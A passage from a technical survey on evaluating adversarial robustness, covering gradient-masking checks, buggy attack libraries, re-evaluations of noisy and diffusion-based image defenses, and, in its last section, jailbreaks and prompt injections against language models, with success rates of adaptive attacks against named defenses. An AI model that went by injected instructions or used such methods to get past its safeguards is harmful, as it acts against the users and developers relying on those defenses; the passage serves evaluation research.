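As controls, the researchers attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 0% for the first and 48% for the second, and all six indicators stayed at 0 for both. The second control is more useful because it shows that the indicators don't always flag a failure when a model remains partly accurate under attack, though one such network isn't enough to estimate a false alarm rate.

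### Malware and speech

Pintor and colleagues also applied the indicators outside image classification. One test used Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, which the attacker tries to fool by adding objects to an app. With up to 5 added objects, the detector caught 58% of the malicious apps, and with up to 25 it caught none. No indicator was 1 in either case. This is reassuring, because the detector is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the attack should work well.

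The indicators were also 0 for an attack on a network that recognizes four spoken words. The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 99% to 0%.

An attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from a program's raw bytes, did worse, leaving 26% robust accuracy. The software detected unavailable gradients, silent success on 12% of programs and unconstrained failure on 30%. The researchers had to adapt the unstable-predictions indicator because bytes have no natural distance between them. They sampled nearby points in the network's internal representation of the bytes and converted them back. They recommended using BPDA and keeping the best result, but didn't report how much these fixes would lower robust accuracy.

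### Attack libraries that returned the last image

Silent success was common because of the software people use to run attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned the last image instead of the best one in the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They recommended that researchers re-evaluate defenses tested with this code once the libraries are fixed.

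How much this matters depends on the model. On a smooth loss surface, the last image usually has nearly the highest loss, and the indicator was 0 for every image on the adversarially trained control. On k-winners-take-all, it was 1 for 23 of the 100 images, all of which had counted as robust. Keeping the best image would by itself have lowered accuracy from 67% to 44%.

The indicator is harder to interpret for a randomized model. For the model that uses input transformations, it was 1 for 33% of images, although only 32% survived the original attack. This would be impossible for a deterministic model, because the indicator can be 1 only for images that survive. The discrepancy probably arose because the model draws a new transformation for each query, so it may misclassify an image once by chance and classify it correctly the next time. The evaluator should test misclassified images repeatedly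 before counting them as successful attacks.

AutoAttack had a related problem. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This doesn't affect an ordinary evaluation, but it weakens a transfer attack, because an image that almost fools the substitute model might still fool the real one.

### An alarm on all six robust models

Pintor and colleagues used both versions of Auto-PGD, at a budget of 8/255, to attack six published defenses that researchers consider robust. Five indicators stayed at 0, but the unconstrained attack failed on some images for every model.

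| Model by | Unconstrained failures, cross-entropy | Unconstrained failures, DLR | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 59% | 55% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 62% | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 62% | 59% |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 47% | 49% |
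| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 64% | 65% |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures prove that something was wrong with the unconstrained attack, but with only ten images per model, the failure rate is very uncertain. Four failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

The cause may also be the way the attack was run without a perturbation budget. The adversarially trained control passed the same check under plain PGD, whose 100 steps of 0.03 could easily cross the whole range of pixel values. Auto-PGD normally sets its step size from the budget, so without one it has no basis for choosing a step size. The published pseudocode for the check also removes the limits on pixel values, so the attack can produce inputs that aren't valid images.

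The original claims depend on accuracy at 8/255, and there is no sign that this was overestimated for the model by Rebuffi and colleagues. Talluri lists RobustBench figures from March 2026 that give a large network by the same group 66.56% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues measured 64% and 65% in the evaluation that raised concern. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so an overestimate of a few points would have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely if the two networks are comparable.

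The model by Stutz and colleagues is much more suspicious. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten images, and the model's 90% accuracy at 8/255 is far above the 71.07% of the best model on Talluri's list. Here the alarm probably did indicate a serious overestimate. Both models trigger the alarm because one failure in ten is enough, so an evaluator should also check the number of failures and whether the measured accuracy is plausible.

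### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack now includes some automatic checks of its own. Pintor and colleagues write that its developers took inspiration from their work. The package warns the user if:

- the model gives different outputs for the same images, which suggests a randomized defense;
- the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits, which can bring back the rounding errors described earlier;
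- the model computes gradients while it classifies, which suggests a defense that runs its own optimization;
- there are too few classes for the DLR loss or the targeted attacks;
- some gradients are zero;
- Square Attack triggers the RobustBench flag described earlier.

The first four checks run before the attacks and use only the first batch of images, which holds up to 250 by default. They take very little compute and catch several situations where AutoAttack is known to be unreliable. But the package only logs a warning and continues, so it still produces a robust accuracy figure. A paper can report that figure without mentioning the warning.

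The package has a separate version for randomized models, which runs Auto-PGD with two losses and averages each gradient over 20 draws. This version leaves out Square Attack, so it can't make the black-box comparison that triggers the last warning. A randomized defense whose gradients are masked for a reason other than randomness may therefore look robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives a large-scale example, estimating that simple randomized ensembles of networks with masked gradients come close to the best known AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

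The warnings also don't cover gradients that are nonzero but misleading, or runs that stop before they converge. The developers could easily add the convergence indicator, because Auto-PGD already tracks its highest loss.

### AttackBench

The indicators and warnings check a single evaluation for faults. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, helps with the earlier decision of which implementation of an attack to use. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The benchmark wraps each model in code that counts the attack's forward passes and gradient computations, stops the attack when it reaches its limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. This prevents an attack from winning only because it used more compute, or losing because it returned its last image rather than its best.

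The score, called local optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved on each image. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget for attack $a$, and $A_*$ the area for the combined best results. Let $\rho$ be the accuracy on clean images and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the combined results bring accuracy to zero. Both areas run from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. The score is

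$$\text{LO} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0 means it found no adversarial example within $\varepsilon_0$.

For example, suppose a model classifies four images correctly. The attack's smallest successful perturbations have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the smallest found by any attack have sizes 2, 3, 4 and 7.

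1. The combined results break every image at a budget of 7, so $\varepsilon_0 = 7$ and $\rho\,\varepsilon_0 = 7$.
2. The area under each curve is the average perturbation, with anything above 7 counted as 7. This gives 4.75 for the attack and 4 for the combined results.
3. The score is (7 − 4.75) / (7 − 4) = 0.75.

Averaging this score over all the models gives the global optimality that determines an attack's rank.

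Implementations of the same attack differed widely. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues report that Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. They attribute gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found five programming errors in the attacks' code. Some attacks crashed under certain conditions, and some libraries couldn't use a different perturbation budget for each image.

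A researcher who ran Auto-PGD from ART could have reported a much higher robust accuracy than one who ran it from AdvLib, even though both papers would name the same attack. It therefore makes sense to report the library and its version along with the attack. The attacks that consistently did well were Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. PDPGD took less compute than Auto-PGD, especially on ImageNet.

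The score cannot show how far all the attacks together fall short of the true optimum. Suppose someone adds a much stronger attack to the example above, and it breaks the four images with perturbations of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Now $\varepsilon_0$ is 2, and the first attack breaks nothing below that budget. Its score drops from 0.75 to 0, although neither the attack nor the model has changed. If a defense masks its gradients from every attack in the benchmark, the best of them will still score close to 1.

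### Auto-ART

Auto-ART, an open-source framework that Talluri published in 2026, tries to detect unreliable gradients before the evaluator spends compute on a full attack. It reports masking if at least two of these three signals appear:

- The average ℓ2 norm of the gradient, which Talluri calls FOSC, is above 0.1.
- The results of white-box and black-box attacks differ by more than 0.15.
- The gradient's sensitivity to small random noise in the input is above 0.1.

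The framework also computes a Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), which measures how well the network separates the classes in its last layer before the logits. If $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between the centers of different classes, and $d_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance from an image to the center of its own class, the index is roughly

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

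with negative values set to 0. If the centers are 10 apart on average and images lie 4 from their own center, the index is 0.6, which Talluri classes as moderate robustness.

Talluri tested the index on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The published values rank 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack, which is impressive for a measure that takes about 12 seconds of GPU time per model. However, the index uses only clean images, so a network that separates them well but whose accuracy collapses under attack could score high. The test couldn't reveal this problem because every network in it had at least 43% robust accuracy.

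The evidence on gradient masking is weaker. Auto-ART detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have masked gradients, or 92%, and Talluri gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%. Talluri chose the gradient norm threshold to reach this rate on those same 12 configurations, so the figure doesn't show how well the framework would do on new ones. The paper's abstract describes the 92% as the share of flagged configurations that had masking, but the experiment measured the share of masked configurations that the framework flagged, which doesn't account for false positives.

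The gradient norm exceeded the threshold for two of the ten RobustBench networks, with values of 0.11 and 0.14. These were also the two least robust networks, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Among the other eight, the norm also tended to be higher when robust accuracy was lower. This pattern fits a simpler explanation than masking, which is that a less robust model has larger gradients because its loss changes faster when the input changes. An undefended network with usable gradients might well exceed the threshold too.

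A network with zero gradients could pass the screening. The norm signal misses it, and so does the noise signal if the surrounding region is flat, because small noise then doesn't change the gradient. Only the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks could reveal the problem, and one signal out of three isn't enough to flag the network. The unavailable-gradients indicator would detect it on the first image with a zero gradient.

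## Defenses that pass the checks and still fall

A failed check proves that an attack is faulty, but many papers cite a clean result as proof that a defense doesn't mask its gradients. They usually rely on the five symptoms from 2018, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that some masked gradients may cause none of them.

### From warning signs to a certificate

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, by Nikola Popovic and colleagues (2022), cites eight papers that use the five symptoms this way. One of them, *HIRE-SNN* (2021), studies spiking networks, and later papers in that field do the same. *HoSNN* (2023) reports that its networks "pass all five tests", *RSC-SNN* (2024) finds "no discernible gradient obfuscation", and *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) says that its defense "passes all checks". *MPD-SGR* (2025) says that FGSM doing worse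 than PGD "certifies the success" of its gradient approximations. But PGD could also beat FGSM with a poor approximation, as long as the approximation helps PGD a little at each step.

Some of these papers also skip the random-sampling check. *HoSNN* argues that it is unnecessary because the gradient attacks work, and *RSC-SNN* makes a similar argument. But the check concerns the inputs on which the gradient attack failed. If PGD breaks 40 images out of 100, random sampling could still break some of the other 60.

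Passing every check is weak evidence against gradient masking if masking is common. Suppose that 50 out of 100 new defenses mask their gradients, that 60% of those show at least one symptom, and that the other 50 show none. Seventy defenses pass, and 20 of them, or 29%, mask their gradients. If 90 of the 100 mask their gradients and the symptom rates stay the same, 46 pass, and 36 of those, or 78%, mask their gradients. The second case may be closer to the truth, since Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defenses other than adversarial training have all been broken.

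### Parametric noise injection

Popovic and colleagues looked for a defense that passes all five checks and still owes its apparent gains to masking. They chose a method from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations every time the network runs:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

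Here $v_i$ is a weight or activation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a learned noise strength. Ordinary training pushes $\alpha$ almost to zero, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the method with adversarial training, which kept the noise fairly strong in several early layers. They reported 45.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD and a gain of 6.8 points over adversarial training alone.

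Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with this defense on 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without noise. The noise strength can be the same for a whole layer, or differ by channel or by individual value. They attacked both kinds of network with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then attacked the noisy networks again with EoT, averaging 25 gradients per step. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

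| Noise | No attack | PGD | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| Weights, by layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, by channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, by value | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Activations, by layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Activations, by channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

Under plain PGD, weight noise with one noise strength per layer seemed to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy. Under PGD with EoT, which averages gradients, the noisy network did more than 6 points worse than the one without noise. The ranking reversed in this way in all 16 settings that the researchers tried, including a budget of 2/255 and a transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

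Averaging alone didn't always reveal the problem. In seven of the 16 settings, the noisy network still looked better under FGSM with EoT, so the attack needed both averaging and several steps.

The noisy networks kept over 40% accuracy in the table because they had also undergone adversarial training. The experiment shows that the noise itself added no robustness, although passing the five checks was supposed to support the claim that it did. One weakness is that Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defense passes all five. Their own results confirm only that PGD beats FGSM on the ImageNet networks. They recommend adding an EoT attack to the checklist but warn that even this won't detect every case.

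### Why a noisy gradient can pass all five checks

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is linear and depends equally on every pixel value, and the attack is limited to four PGD steps. Random noise gives each gradient sign only a 60% chance of being correct, independently at every step.

A single step of size ε moves 60% of the pixels the right way and 40% the wrong way, so the loss rises by 20% of the largest possible amount. Under PGD, each pixel drifts toward the correct limit in a random walk. In the long run, each position is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as the one a step further from that limit. Averaging over the nine possible positions, from −4 to 4, gives 2.24 steps in the right direction, or 56% of the largest possible rise.

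The noisy attack is therefore about as strong as a perfect attack with 56% of the budget. An evaluator who runs it at 8/255 measures robustness at about 4.5/255, and none of the five checks detects this:

| Expected result | What the noisy attack does |
|---|---|
| Iterative beats single-step | PGD achieves 56% of the possible rise and a single step 20% |
| White-box beats black-box | A transferred perturbation that is right for 65% of pixels achieves only 30% |
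| An unbounded attack always succeeds | The pixels keep drifting the right way until the model errs |
| Random sampling finds nothing new | Random changes cancel out and achieve about 0% |
| A larger budget helps | 56% of a larger budget is a larger change |

The doubling test passes too, because the loss levels off at 56%. Restarts don't help, because the errors average out over thousands of pixels, so every run ends at nearly the same loss. Averaging 25 gradients at each step raises the chance of a correct sign to about 90%, if the noise is Gaussian, and the attack then reaches 97% of the possible rise. Shorter steps also help, because the noise averages out over time. With enough steps a quarter as long, plain PGD reaches about 88%.

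### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defense that Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated in 2024 combined noise with a second source of masking. Its designers thought it was robust partly because it had high accuracy under AutoAttack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) also reported that attacks on the model made changes that people could interpret. For example, 400 gradient steps from a uniform gray image toward a class produced a picture with recognizable features of that class.

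The gray-image result amounts to passing the unbounded check, because the attack could reach the chosen class when there was no limit on how much it could change the image. Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but such gradients don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defense that also had interpretable gradients and turned out to have low robustness.

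The defense showed several signs of masking. On the binarization test, the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The loss surface was full of large spikes. When they froze the defense's random choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a deep local minimum. When they averaged over the randomness instead, it was fairly smooth with small spikes.

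The other source of masking was CrossMax, which combines predictions from the network's layers. It rescales the layers' scores and then outputs the third-highest score for each class. The gradient for a class therefore passes through only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can switch which ones. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the model easy to attack, and many of the images that fooled the averaging version also fooled the real defense, so CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples. The success of attacks on the averaging version would not have shown this by itself, because CrossMax could have been making the model robust.

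The table shows how accuracy fell as the attack improved. Each figure is an average over ten runs on 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging version, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

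Plain PGD with 500 steps already beat AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps, consistent with the model above, where many short steps average out the noise. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from transferring an attack on the averaging version. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is one of the 2018 symptoms, but evaluators would have seen it only if they had chosen a substitute without CrossMax.

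The size of the drop was briefly disputed because the bug described earlier let the first version of the attack exceed its budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the perturbations could reach 160/255. The first version had reported accuracy near zero, and fixing the bug raised it by roughly 11 to 14 points.

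Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense that uses all 54 layers. The 13.8% is for a different model, so the two results don't conflict. Like any accuracy measured under attack, the 20% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Fort adds that some successful attacks change what people see. An audience at a lecture mostly agreed with the model's wrong label on two attacked images. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images and the audience had a short list of possible answers, but it gives some reason to question whether every change within 8/255 preserves the correct label.

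### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion purifiers are also random, and their long computation makes gradients hard to obtain. The original evaluation of DiffPure used AutoAttack with an estimated gradient and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The estimate came from the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backward instead of storing every step.

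*DiffAttack* (2023) found that diffusion purifiers with few steps were vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. If a defense seems to get stronger as its gradients get harder to compute, the evaluator should suspect that the attack's gradients are inaccurate.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind earlier attacks and found faults even where it was supposed to compute exact gradients. Such code uses gradient checkpointing, and the steps it recomputes have to match the original ones. The main faults were:

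- **Mismatched times.** A common software library stored the time of each step in a different number format from the attack code. The rounding differences accumulated, and on one test image the gradient's error was as large as the gradient itself after 100 steps, DiffPure's standard setting for CIFAR-10. This probably affected several earlier attacks.
- **Missing paths.** Some purifiers use the original image to guide every step. Earlier attacks ignored how changing the image changes the guidance. For one such purifier, GDMP, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
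- **Mismatched step lengths.** One attack computed the purification in short steps but the gradient as if the steps had been longer.

Each of these faults can produce a finite, nonzero gradient, so counting unusable gradients wouldn't reveal them. EoT wouldn't fix them either, because averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones.

The other problem was that most evaluations scored the defense by purifying the final attacked image once and checking the label, which is a single draw from a random process. Kassis and colleagues also used two other scores. The worst-case score counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every one of several purifications. The majority-vote score uses the most common label, so it describes a different defense that purifies each image several times. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

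| Gradient | Scoring | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint estimate | One purification | Smaller | 70.64% |
| Exact in principle, earlier code | One purification | Smaller | 62.11% |
| Exact, repaired code | One purification | Smaller | 48.05% |
| Exact, repaired code | Worst of 20, final image only | Smaller | 30.86% |
| Exact, repaired code | Worst of 10 at every attack step | Larger | 17.19% |
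| Exact, repaired code | Majority vote of 10 | Larger | 39.45% |

The attacks in the table also differ in number of steps and draws, so the rows don't isolate the effect of each change. An approximate gradient from 2023 had already reduced accuracy to 48.28% with one purification, practically the same as with the repaired code. The exact gradient had a clearer advantage under majority vote, where it reduced accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the approximation.

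The worst-case score exaggerates the attack's effect. It covers ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps, or up to 1,000 in total. If the model misclassified an image in 0.1% of runs regardless of the attack, it would have a 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 runs. Kassis and colleagues compare the 17.19% with a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which they measured with only one purification. Scoring unattacked images over the same number of purifications would give a fairer baseline. The majority-vote comparison doesn't have this problem, and it shows accuracy falling from 91.02% to 39.45%.

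The gradient repairs mattered most for the guided purifiers. GDMP's original evaluation reported 90.06% accuracy under an attack that ignored the purifier, and attacking with the exact gradient reduced this to 19.53%. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores guidance has no meaningful gradient. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications.

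Researchers disagree about whether EoT misleads attacks on purifiers. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all purifications creates conflicting gradients, and their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues found a mismatch between the forward and backward steps in the DiffHammer code and repeated the comparison with correct gradients. Under majority vote, DiffHammer beat the ordinary averaging attack on DiffPure by three images out of 256, but did worse on GDMP, where it left 25.39% accuracy and the ordinary attack left 16.80%. These results favor ordinary averaging, at least when the gradients are exact.

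Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits how different the image looks, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote of 128. The threat model is different, so this result doesn't lower the figures for 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas found 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same attack and report that their own purifier did much better. They also tried attacks transferred from a standard purifier, but resisting those is weaker evidence of robustness.

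### Oscillatory predictive learning

The 2026 paper by Habibi and colleagues shows how researchers use the checks now. Its classifier, OPL, contains units that synchronize like coupled oscillators. The units start in random states, and the network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It never trains on adversarial examples. The table gives OPL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

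| Attack | Access to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | Outputs only | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Full | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Full | 76.10% |
| Randomized AutoAttack, 20 draws per step | Full | 76.63% |
| PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, transferred | None | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are informative. This is little reassurance, because Square Attack is weak against randomized models.

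The transfer attack, which was made without using OPL, broke more images than PGD did, even though PGD had full access, five restarts and 100 steps. If both attacks used the same images, PGD missed adversarial examples on at least 5.5% of them. OPL's robust accuracy is then at most about 70.6%, and it could be as low as 60% if an image counts as robust only when it survives both attacks. The transfer attack was also stronger with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% under the transfer attack and 82.11% under PGD.

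Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer result is lower, at 70.59%, and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. Still, their headline figure is 76.63%, which they describe as 5.34 points better than the best earlier randomized defense, DiffPure, credited with 71.29%. The transfer result is below DiffPure's figure, which is itself probably much too high.

Without predictive pretraining, the oscillator network had lower accuracy under randomized AutoAttack (64.98%) than under the transfer attack (67.05%), as expected. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from gradients that became less useful to the attacker.

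Randomness is probably not the main cause. A version with fixed starting states, trained with slightly different settings, kept 76.81% accuracy. More EoT draws can't help against a deterministic model, so the cause may be the repeated oscillator updates or the loss. The fixed version is also easier to test further, since an evaluator can run the standard AutoAttack on it, with targeted losses and Square Attack.

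Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%, so the attack code clearly works on that network. The network would also be a good substitute model, because it is much closer to OPL than a ResNet-50 is, and adversarial examples made on it might transfer better. Two training runs with identical listed settings had very different robust accuracies, 75.85% and 30.13%, much like the unstable TRADES runs.

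### Extra tests for randomized and iterative defenses

The number of EoT draws needs its own convergence test. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for one image and measured how much the results differed. The differences shrank quickly up to about 64 draws and then leveled off. Earlier attacks on purifiers had typically used 10 to 20 draws. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy instead and found no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws. An evaluator can double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

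Attacking a purifier with many draws takes a lot of compute. On one high-end GPU, an attack step on a CIFAR-10 image took Kassis and colleagues about 17 seconds with 10 draws and 53 seconds with 128. At the higher setting, 100 steps take almost an hour and a half for each image that survives. It makes sense to attack all the images with fewer draws first, then use many draws on a sample of the survivors.

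To check that the gradient is exact, Kassis and colleagues compare every intermediate image recomputed during the backward pass with the one from the forward pass. The two should match exactly. This doesn't detect a missing path, such as ignored guidance, so the evaluator should also compare the gradient with the loss itself. With the randomness frozen, let $g$ be the computed gradient, $v$ the vector of its signs, and $\delta$ a small distance. If the loss is smooth at that scale, then

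$$\frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta} \approx \langle g, v \rangle = \lVert g \rVert_1$$

If the computed gradient gives a slope of 40 and the measured slope is 2, the code is probably differentiating something other than the real defense. The evaluator should try several values of $\delta$, because rounding errors distort the measured slope when $\delta$ is too small, and curvature distorts it when $\delta$ is too large. BPDA will normally fail this test because it uses an approximate gradient by design.

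The evaluator then needs to test each final image several times with fresh randomness, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on how those trials are scored. Suppose the model misclassifies every attacked image in 10% of runs. Its accuracy is 90% with one trial per image, 35% if any error in ten trials counts as a failure, and almost 100% under a majority vote of ten. The evaluator should apply the same score to clean images and choose one that fits how people will use the model. For example, a spammer can submit the same image to a filter thousands of times, while a login system may block an attacker after ten attempts.

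## Applying the checks to attacks on language models

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time, much like the randomized defenses above. Researchers mostly study two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer a request that the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads for another person, to make the model act against that person's wishes. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. For jailbreaks, an automated judge, often another language model, labels the answers as successes or failures.

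### What changes when the input is text

Text has no natural equivalent of the ε that limits changes to an image, because replacing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas raising a pixel value by 8/255 doesn't change what a picture shows. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes limiting how improbable the attacker's text may be, based on how often short sequences of words occur. More often, researchers limit the attacker's effort, counted in attempts, calls to the model or total computation. These measures are incomplete too. For example, when an attacker takes a ready-made jailbreak from a list, counting computation leaves out the time people spent writing it.

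Gradients are also less useful, because the attacker has to jump from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. Suppose an attack is trying to lower a loss that follows $L(t) = 3 - 2t + 4t^2$ between the current token at $t=0$ and a replacement at $t=1$. The slope at the start is −2, so a linear estimate gives a loss of 1 at the replacement, but the actual loss there is 5. A step to $t=0.25$ would lower the loss, but no token exists at that point. The best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to see which of them lower the loss.

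Even a perfectly optimized loss may not measure the harmful behavior. GCG typically raises the probability that the answer opens with a particular agreeable phrase, but a model can open that way and continue with nonsense. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated outputs from different stages of several attacks, and the ratings showed no clear rise in harmfulness as optimization went on. Evaluators checking convergence should therefore plot the success rate as well as the loss.

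### "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-evaluated 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of known attacks or weak optimization that ignored the defense. The new evaluation used gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the automated attack they expected to work best.

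Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defenses. The rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to resist prompt injections. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel, a detector that reportedly missed almost no attacks, failed in every case.

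The other seven defenses are easier to compare because Nasr and colleagues tested them on the same prompt-injection benchmark, AgentDojo. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's fixed attack and for the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | Fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
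| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The first row is the undefended-model control, which applies to text unchanged. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack fails completely even without a defense, so its 0% success rate against each defense is not evidence that any of them works.

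The search also fails in some scenarios against undefended GPT-5 Mini, so its lower success rates are hard to interpret. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text to draw more of the model's attention to it, seems to cut the success rate from 75% to 47%. But the search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs. In the human competition, 0.4% and 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, at two reasoning settings, compared with 0.5% and 0.2% without it. Those figures cover only one scenario, but they provide no evidence that Spotlighting helped. Several independent searches per scenario would be a better test.

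PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. As with image classifiers that can reject inputs, the evaluator has to report this drop next to the attack's success rate.

The gap between the old and new results shows that the first evaluations mostly measured resistance to attacks that already existed. It doesn't show how much each improvement in the attack contributed, because the new attackers had more compute, more feedback and often more knowledge of the defense. One comparison isolates the effect of knowledge, using MELON, a defense that runs the model twice and compares its actions. The search succeeded on 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and on 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

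### Comparing search with people and fixed prompts

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The search had usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so it would have passed the doubling test even though it missed attacks that people found.

Much of the human advantage probably came from having so many people try. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Hundreds of people working separately are a bit like hundreds of restarts, so the search might catch up with more independent runs.

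The evaluator should also score human attacks per scenario. Many submissions came from beginners or people repeating themselves. On some challenges the success rate per submission rounded to 0.0%, even though competitors beat every challenge. A small team could easily have concluded that the defenses in those challenges were secure.
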